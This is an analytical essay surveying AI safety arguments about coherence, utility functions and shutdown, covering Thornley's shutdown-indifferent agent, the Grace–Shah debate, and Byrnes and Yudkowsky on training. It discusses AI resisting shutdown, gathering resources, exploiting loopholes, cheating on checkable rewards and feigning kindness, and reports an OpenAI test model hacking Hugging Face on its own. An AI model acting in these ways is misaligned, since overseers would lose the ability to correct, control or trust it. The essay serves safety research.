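An agent that maximizes its expected number of paperclips resists shutdown. Thornley's agent compares the choices separately for each length of run. Allowing shutdown gives 1 paperclip instead of 0 if the agent runs for one step, and 3 instead of 2 if it runs for two, so allowing shutdown is better either way. Resisting only raises the chance of a longer run, which the agent doesn't prefer to a shorter one.

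To derive this, Thornley must also assume that if an agent lacks a preference between several things, it won't give anything up to change their chances. For example, if an ice cream shop chooses your flavour by spinning a wheel, and you have no preference among the flavours on it, you wouldn't bribe the server to make one of them more likely. Together with some other conditions, this assumption implies that the agent never resists shutdown when some way of allowing it is at least as good for every possible length and better for at least one.

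Thornley argues that an agent with no preference between running for different lengths of time need not choose at random between resisting and allowing shutdown. He says a competent agent would never be certain how long it will run, so both options give some chance to every length, as in the table, and the agent can have preferences between such options.

He accepts that the agent might still prevent shutdown by accident. If the best place for a paperclip factory happened to be on top of the off switch, the agent would build it there. But it wouldn't seek out the switch, so several off switches in different places should be enough to guard against this.

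Thorstad's main objection is that longer histories are often better and an agent should be able to take this into account. He discusses experiments by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who trained simple agents to collect coins in a small grid while choosing randomly among the possible lengths of the game. In one of Thorstad's examples, the game lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button. An ordinary agent would learn to press the button and collect more coins, but an agent trained to choose the length randomly would press it only half the time, however many coins the longer game offered.

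Thornley's paperclip example shows a similar drawback. Suppose the threat is a worn battery instead of a person with a switch, and replacing the battery takes as much effort as resisting did. The numbers stay the same, so the agent doesn't replace it and makes an expected 1.2 paperclips instead of 1.8. People would have to maintain the agent because it wouldn't make the effort to maintain itself. That may be acceptable for a machine in a factory, but less so for one working where nobody can reach it.

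Thorstad considers the loss of performance a serious drawback if AI systems would respect shutdown requests anyway. The proposal is more attractive to someone who doubts that training can reliably make them do so, because it is meant to work even if the AI has the wrong goals.

Thornley's agent still has a reason to gather resources, since more steel means more paperclips for any given length. So an agent can have a reason to gather resources without having a reason to resist shutdown. The table below compares the kinds of utility and preference discussed so far. "Only if scripted" means the agent does something only if its favoured history happens to include it.

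| What the agent cares about | Reason to survive? | Reason to gather resources? | Reason to resist shutdown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its present act only | No | No | Only if resisting is the favoured act |
| Correct choices, one point each, summed over time | Yes, if it can prolong its run | Only if they prolong its run | Yes, if resisting earns more points than it costs |
| One exact history, including its acts | Only if scripted | Only if scripted | Only if scripted |
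| Nothing (constant utility) | No | No | No, and no reason to allow it |
| The final state | Usually | Yes, if they make a better state more likely | Usually |
| The course of outside events, however it comes about | Usually, and more often than for final states | Yes, if they make a better course more likely | Usually, and more often than for final states |
| The final state, with 0 for disabling its off switch | Usually | Yes, if they make a better state more likely | Yes, but only by other means |
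| Histories compared only with others of equal length | Not at any cost | Yes, if they improve histories of a given length | Not at any cost |

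## Would training or self-correction make an AI care about outcomes?

An AI that cares about the final state of the world usually has a reason to resist shutdown, while one that cares only about its present act usually does not. Which kind people end up with depends on how AI systems get their preferences and what could change them later. Grace thinks inconsistency itself pushes agents towards goals, because an agent with conflicting preferences has a reason to change them. Others expect training to push agents towards goals.

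### Alex and Assistant-Bot

Shah showed that an agent that maximizes expected utility could behave in any way at all. Grace makes two objections to his argument. The first is that coherence may still make some behaviour much more likely, even if it doesn't rule any out. The second follows from her mentalism, the view that whether an agent is coherent depends on the preferences and beliefs it actually has.

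Grace calls the twitching creature Alex. We can explain Alex's movements by supposing that it wants exactly those twitches. But suppose Alex has preferences of its own, and they conflict. If it can notice the conflict and alter itself, Grace expects it to do so, which will change its behaviour regardless of how we explained the earlier twitches.

Her more realistic example is Assistant-Bot, which buys things for its owner. It agrees to a gym membership at $5 a week, then to an upgrade at $7 that adds morning classes, and then to a discount of $1 a week for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 a week and can't go to the morning classes, the only thing the upgrade added.

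Perhaps Assistant-Bot just likes agreeing to things, or wants to keep talking to the gym's sales program. Either preference would make its choices consistent. Grace supposes instead that it wants its owner to have a membership, preferably a good one, and also to have money, but weighs these wants differently from one comparison to the next. It treated the morning classes as worth at least $2 a week when it bought them, and no more than $1 when it gave them up. Since it prefers money to nothing, it has a reason to change how it chooses, and its owner and maker have a similar reason to change it.

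Grace therefore expects pressure towards coherence from the agent itself, from the people or selection processes that produce it, and from competition with more coherent agents. She works out only the first in detail. For that pressure to arise, the agent must have inner preferences, as the couples in her parked-car example do, and be able to notice a conflict among them, care about it and do something about it.

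### Where self-correction leads

Shah could accept this and still reply that a coherent agent may do nothing but twitch. Grace answers that a reformed agent will probably resemble the agent it was before, with less internal conflict. Suppose a creature doesn't mind buying or selling red balls at any price between ten and fifteen blue ones. Someone could sell it a red ball for fifteen and buy it back for ten. If the creature reforms, it is more likely to settle on a price of twelve than to start wanting a particular sequence of red and blue balls, or something unrelated to balls.

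A creature that trades off its aims at a fixed rate will also waste less. If two people who want to go to different places keep taking turns at the wheel, neither will get as far toward their destination as they would driving alone. The creature still wants much the same things as before but gets more of them, which makes it more goal-directed in Shah's informal sense.

Grace concludes that self-correction will rarely produce an agent that wants a complicated series of twitches, the exact history that was going to happen anyway, or nothing at all, because few starting points lead to such preferences. An AI with anything like preferences probably begins by caring about more ordinary things, such as money, points or clicks. She accepts that someone could deliberately build an agent that wants to twitch.

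Wentworth and Lorell's theorem holds an agent's policy fixed, and a few conflicting choices can then leave constant utility, which amounts to indifference, as the only function that fits the policy. But an agent that corrects itself can change its policy, so the theorem doesn't show that indifference is a likelier result than she allows. People who notice a small inconsistency in what they want don't usually conclude that they are indifferent to everything.

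The claim that reformed agents resemble their earlier selves can also count against Grace's conclusion. Suppose Alex's urges are only about its movements, and it prefers left to right, right to staying still, and staying still to left. Reversing any one of these preferences makes the ranking consistent, but Alex still has no interest in what happens after it moves. Grace acknowledges that the result depends on what an agent's preferences are like to begin with. They might be comparisons between pairs of things, rules that link situations to acts, or feelings about options combined with prohibitions. Self-correction could make an agent better at pursuing outcomes it already cares about, but her argument doesn't show how it could make an agent start caring about outcomes.

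Some strange preferences are also consistent, so an AI that has them is under no internal pressure to change them. For example, an AI could consistently value a red ball at fifteen blue ones on Tuesdays and at ten on other days. Its owner may still want to change it because its preferences conflict with hers. If she has refused to pay $13 for a red ball and the AI then buys her one for $15 because it is Tuesday, together they have done worse than they could have.

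Nobody knows how strong any of this pressure is. Grace notes that people still violate the independence axiom after hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution, though well-designed computers have sometimes quickly achieved things that took humans that long. A reader of her essay suggested that an agent might find an easy way around each trap instead of making its preferences consistent. Assistant-Bot, for example, could refuse all further offers from gyms. It would then lose no more money to them and have less reason to examine its other preferences.

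### Weak goals and strong goals

The AI Impacts summary adds a condition to Grace's conclusion. An AI will face some pressure towards coherence, and arguably towards goals, if it is already at least slightly goal-directed. Shah's reply to Grace concerns this condition, because he rejected the step from being intelligent to caring about anything at all.

Grace then proposed separating weak goals from strong ones. An agent has weak goals if, for example, it twitches because of fleeting, sometimes conflicting urges towards different outcomes. It has strong goals if it systematically brings some of those outcomes about. Pressure towards coherence could turn weak goals into strong ones. Shah agreed that this argument makes sense, but said the step from intelligence to weak goals is the doubtful one.

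Shah thought that a superintelligent expert system, a program that applies a large store of specialist knowledge, might not care about anything. He also questioned whether GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, cared about anything. He thought it reasonable on balance to assume that a superintelligent AI would care about something, but he didn't find this obvious and thought it would depend on how people built the system.

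Grace pictured a slope of goal-directedness with a force pulling agents up it. She thought the force was probably absent at the very bottom, but didn't know whether it becomes strong as soon as an agent leaves the bottom or only near the top. Shah agreed. They therefore differ little about the direction of the pressure, and neither claims to know how strong it is.

Part of their disagreement came from the title of Shah's essay, which originally used the word "imply". In ordinary English, evidence can imply something by making it likely, but Shah meant logical implication. A reader suggested "entail", which the title now uses.

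A commenter on that essay thought that even a partly goal-directed AI would tend to become fully goal-directed, because the part with goals would remove behaviour that didn't serve them. Shah was wary of dividing an AI into parts like this, and pointed out that proving this would require some assumption about what the rest of the AI is like.

Training was a better reason for him to expect goals. When he wrote the essay in 2018, he doubted that deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns from rewards, would lead to general AI. He later thought this was more likely, so he expected powerful systems to be more goal-directed than he had before. He still didn't think it was clear that such training produces goals.

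### Does an inconsistent agent have to lose anything?

Grace's argument assumes that incoherent agents waste things they value. Thornley reviewed the results that AI safety writers had cited for this assumption. None of them proves that an agent that doesn't maximize expected utility is liable to choose a dominated strategy, which is one that is worse than another strategy by some standard the agent cares about and isn't better by any.

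The theorems of Savage and Jeffrey, like von Neumann and Morgenstern's, don't involve losses. Dutch book arguments show that someone whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability may accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money, but they restrict only beliefs, not preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest to connecting expected utility with avoiding losses. It shows that a rule for choosing acts based on observations is undominated exactly when it maximizes expected utility for some assignment of probabilities that gives every possible circumstance a nonzero probability. However, it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

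A money pump exists for incomplete preferences, but an agent with such preferences can avoid it. Suppose the woman who can't rank a Fabergé egg against her wedding album has the egg and a dollar. Someone offers to trade her the album for both, and will then offer to trade the egg alone back for the album. She loses a dollar if she accepts both trades, but her preferences don't require her to accept either. If she never takes anything she likes less than an option she has turned down, she will keep the album after giving up the egg and the dollar.

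Thornley also showed that this rule never makes her act against her preferences, provided that her strict preferences are transitive and she foresees every offer. Suppose she has turned down A and must now choose between B and C. The rule could make her act against her preferences only if it excluded B, because she likes B less than A, and left her with C, which she likes even less. But then both B and C are worse than A, so she would have foreseen this and kept A.

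Defenders of coherence arguments answer that an agent can also do badly by passing up gains. Suppose a collector judges paintings by their beauty and by their sentimental value, and prefers one to another only if it is at least as good in both respects and better in one. A dealer will toss a coin and offer her one of two swaps. If it lands heads, she can gain 10 points of beauty and lose 1 point of sentimental value. If it lands tails, she can gain 10 points of sentimental value and lose 1 point of beauty. She has no preference for or against either swap on its own, so she may refuse whichever she is offered. But a plan to accept whichever she is offered would gain her an expected 4.5 points in both respects, so by her own standards it is better than a plan to refuse.

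If she adopts the plan, she acts as if she had fixed an exchange rate between beauty and sentimental value. Any rate from a tenth of a point to ten points of one for each point of the other would do, so the plan makes her choices more definite without making her preferences complete. She could choose the plan as a whole and still have no preference about each swap. The answer therefore suggests some pressure towards completeness, but it doesn't establish Thornley's missing theorem. Such pressure would be a problem for his shutdown proposal, which relies on an AI continuing to lack preferences between histories of different lengths.

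### What reinforcement learning would remove

In the second half of 2026, Yudkowsky commented on Shah's essay with an argument that didn't rely on theorems. He used the familiar example of someone who pays for a series of fruit swaps and ends up with the fruit they started with. If we train an AI by grading it on later results, strategies that run in circles will get lower grades. Natural selection has treated organisms the same way, so in daily life they mostly behave as if they ranked what they want. An AI could in principle have an overwhelming preference for histories that contain circular trades, but Yudkowsky thought reinforcement learning would eliminate that preference.

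In July, a model that OpenAI was testing hacked the firm Hugging Face on its own, according to CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026). Yudkowsky argued that the model would have been too incoherent to do this if training left AI systems with arbitrary preferences over histories.

A reply, apparently by Byrnes, divided the case for danger into two premises, that the agent cares about outcomes and that a highly competent agent that does so will seek power and protect itself. Shah's point was that the argument needs both, since an agent that wants only to act at random threatens nobody, however competent it is. One reason to accept the first premise, from Yudkowsky's comment, is that people train AI systems on results. The reply's author agreed that they already do, especially when they reward a model for answers that a program can check. The author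 expected powerful AI to care almost exclusively about outcomes, but thought it important for safety research that nobody had proved this.

Reinforcement learning removes a preference only if acting on it lowers the score. Suppose we reward a delivery robot for arriving quickly. Training will discourage a preference for driving in circles, because that makes the robot late, but it won't affect a preference for turning left when two routes are equally fast. A preference for never lying to customers might also survive, if lying didn't speed up deliveries. So Yudkowsky's argument works against wasteful preferences over histories, which were the ones he had in mind, but not against many others.

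Training also grades behaviour, and a learned habit can avoid circles as well as a plan can. Another commenter on Shah's essay described how the chess program AlphaZero might learn to shut down other programs on its computer without having any representation of them. AlphaZero uses memory to examine many possible continuations of a game. If it used all the memory, the operating system might close other programs to free some. AlphaZero could then search further and evaluate positions more accurately. Training could strengthen whatever way of searching had caused this, and someone watching might conclude that AlphaZero wanted more memory.

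One participant then wanted the term "coherence arguments" to include arguments like Yudkowsky's. Another, probably Byrnes, replied that Yudkowsky had combined a prediction that developers will keep rewarding success at long tasks with a claim that agents which steer effectively towards outcomes will act like utility maximizers. People have usually used the term only for the second.

His example was a classroom of teenagers trading imaginary shares. They want the prices to show their favourite silly numbers and don't care about ending the lesson with the most pretend money, so they leave many easy profits untaken. His opponent answered that such players would soon run out of money, and that consistent traders would then dominate the market. This is Grace's pressure from competition, and it works in the classroom only if somebody there wants the money, since otherwise no one takes the easy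 profits.

### Wanting paperclips and people in control

An AI trained on results might care about outcomes and other things too. In the 2021 essay with the diner and the waiter, Byrnes sketched an AI that gives each possible plan one score for how well it fits the idea that there will eventually be many paperclips, and another for how well it fits the idea that humans will remain in control. The AI then picks the plan with the best combined score, perhaps a weighted average of the two.

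Suppose it has three plans, and both scores run from 0 to 10.

| Plan | Paperclips | People remain in control | Average with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seize every factory | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Run one factory with permission | 6 | 9 | 7.5 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 10 | 5 |

With equal weights, the AI runs one factory. It also has a reason to let people switch it off, because a plan that included resisting them would score badly on control.

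The word "remain" is essential. In a comment on a later essay, *Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025), Byrnes considers an AI that wants him to end up with power. Its best plan might be to lock him up somewhere safe, gather as much power as it can and hand it all to him later. An AI that wanted him to remain in power throughout couldn't do that. Its preference is about the whole course of events, but more than one history would satisfy it, so the AI can still choose among means.

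One objection is that the AI's behavior depends on the weights. In the table, the AI runs one factory only if control has between about 31 and 86 percent of the weight. With less, it seizes every factory, and with more, it does nothing. If the score for paperclips had no upper limit, enough paperclips could outweigh any loss of control.

Another difficulty is that the AI would use its own idea of what it means for people to remain in control. If it learned this idea from ordinary cases, a search through millions of plans could find one that fits the idea but horrifies people, such as persuading them never to want to intervene. Thornley raises a similar worry, that what counts as resisting shutdown depends on what people want.

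Byrnes argued that the AI would use its present preferences to judge any plan to remove its concern for human control, or to build a successor without it, and that such a plan would score badly on control. This argument doesn't cover an AI that changes itself by accident. An AI that makes fewer paperclips for the sake of human control may also lose out to one that doesn't limit itself this way.

### Did Byrnes misread Yudkowsky?

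In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes calls an agent a pure consequentialist if it has only preferences about future states, unlike the diner who enjoys making the waiter run. He strongly expects superintelligent AI to have some preferences about future states, because the best way to achieve ambitious things is to want them achieved. But he thinks it could have other preferences too. He wrote that Yudkowsky and some others seemed to expect pure consequentialism by default.

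Several commenters objected. One found nothing in the writings Byrnes had linked to that limits an AI's preferences to the future, and added that nobody thinks rational people care only about the distant future, since they spend money on theme parks. The commenter argued that when Yudkowsky calls a choice incoherent, he states what the person wants or makes it obvious from the example. Yudkowsky also discusses someone who wants to feel certain while deciding, and doesn't call that want improper.

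Byrnes answered that Yudkowsky also predicts humans won't be able to see an advanced AI defeating its own purposes. No outside observer could see any agent do this without assuming something about what the agent's preferences concern, so Yudkowsky must have been making such an assumption.

Another commenter thought that Yudkowsky used "consequentialism" more broadly, to mean choosing among whole courses of events. In this commenter's view, smart AI systems will maximize utility over such courses, but Byrnes needs to write down the utility function he has in mind. If he tried, he might find it very complicated, and so unlikely to result from training. It isn't enough to say that the AI will follow one utility function in some situations and another in others, because an AI following the first has a reason to alter itself so that it always follows it.

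Byrnes conceded that he hadn't written such a function down. He remained unpersuaded about Yudkowsky, but he added a note to the essay that he might be misreading him and stopped making the claim. It seems fair to ask Byrnes for a utility function, because his paperclip sketch left the weights and concepts open. Complexity is harder to judge, because the complexity of "people remain in control" depends on which concepts the AI already has.

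### Rivals, successors and loopholes

Byrnes considers three arguments for this view. The first is that purely consequentialist AI systems will outcompete the others. He replies that he expects a single AI to gain control of the world, and that it could do so without being a pure consequentialist. The mathematician John von Neumann, like everyone, cared about things besides distant results. Yet an AI equivalent to a million very fast copies of him, in constant communication, could presumably stop anyone from building a rival. This reply depends on the prediction that a single AI will win. If many systems compete for a long time, even small disadvantages could matter.

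The second argument is that preferences compete within the AI, and that as it reflects on what it wants, its preferences about future states will override the rest. Byrnes thinks this is probably wrong or at least overstated, though he isn't sure. He objects to treating "optimization pressure" as an outside force, since a superintelligent AI will optimize only what it wants to optimize, by methods it is willing to use. He also objects to picturing the AI's other preferences as rules it obeys grudgingly while looking for loopholes, because someone who sincerely wants to be a good friend applies all their intelligence to being one.

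A commenter answered that an AI that wants there to be more human lives will build a successor that wants the same, but an AI that only objects to committing murder itself may have no reason to pass the objection on. The second AI might also lose the objection when it modifies itself, the commenter argued, since altering oneself is much like building a successor.

The same commenter thought that even an enthusiastic agent looks for unusual ways to get everything it wants, which others would call loopholes. A person who finds insects disgusting may be happy to have someone else pick them up. If disgust got in the way of their other aims, they might choose to get rid of it. Wanting to be a good friend seems more stable only because it comes with concern for how the friend's life goes.

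Byrnes replied that a want such as "people continuously keep power" isn't about who does what, so an AI would have reason to build it into its successors. He thought a sense of responsibility might also give an AI reason to build in friendship. If he built a robot to murder his friend, he would still be a bad friend even though he hadn't pulled the trigger himself. He acknowledged that this notion of responsibility might have loopholes or might not survive careful thought.

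Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, raised the case of an honest and loyal AI whose developers ask it to build a successor with the same qualities. He expected the AI either to try or to admit that it wouldn't. He found it bizarre to suppose that an agent would endorse a principle on reflection but not pass it on, since an agent's future self is a kind of successor. The commenter agreed that such an AI would preserve its principles, but said nobody knows how to build one that would stay loyal after large increases in its intelligence and options. Greenblatt thought developers could test for the right qualities, provided the AI wasn't scheming to deceive them.

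The argument about successors is strongest against preferences that mention the agent itself, such as "I don't kill". Act-based utility is an extreme example because it gives an agent no reason to care what its successor does. But the argument doesn't show that only preferences about final states persist. For example, the musician who wants to play a song right through could also want songs to be played to the end, whoever plays them.

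### What training on results selects

The third argument is that training selects whatever gets the highest score, and a system that explicitly pursues the score and nothing else would do best. As training methods improve, real systems should become more like it. But as Turner points out, a reward isn't a goal. A system with the right response to every situation in training would score just as well, so we need another reason to expect a system that pursues the score, for example that it copes better with new situations.

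Byrnes thinks the answer depends on the kind of training. Language models first learn to predict human-written text, so they do much of what people would do in similar circumstances. He illustrates this with partly invented numbers for a difficult proof. Before training, a model might have a 1 in 10⁵⁰ chance of writing the proof correctly. The chance might rise to 0.1 percent after the model learns from human text, 1 percent after training on ratings, and 30 percent after training on problems with checkable answers. The first stage multiplies the chance by 10⁴⁷, and the other two together multiply it by 300.

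Most kindness in human writing isn't a cover for betrayal, so Byrnes expects most of the kindness that models learn from it to be genuine too. Training on ratings makes models less rude and erratic, but it can't select for kindness that will last over kindness that would end at the first good opportunity for betrayal, since both earn the same ratings. Training on checkable answers selects for success by any means, including cheating where the checks allow it. Byrnes therefore expects models to become less trustworthy as more of their behaviour comes from this kind of training.

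Some reinforcement learning methods don't reward distant results. In one called MONA, a system gets credit at each step for the immediate result and for an overseer's judgement of the step, but none for what happens later. This gives it less incentive to learn multi-step plans that exploit the reward. The overseer still has to recognize good steps, which gets harder as systems become more capable than the people who judge them.

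Byrnes's main concern is a future kind of AI that would learn almost everything by reinforcement, as he believes people do, without being trained to imitate text. For such an AI, he thinks the argument from training points to something "real and scary". Developers usually reward a system for what it visibly does or brings about. Byrnes calls these rewards behaviourist, in a different sense from the behaviourist reading of utility. A system can earn them by pretending to care about people.

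Byrnes believes that the human brain also rewards people for some of their thoughts about others, and that this is how they come to feel compassion and to want to follow norms for their own sake. If so, a reward function that makes an AI care about more than outcomes probably exists, but he says nobody yet knows how to write it.
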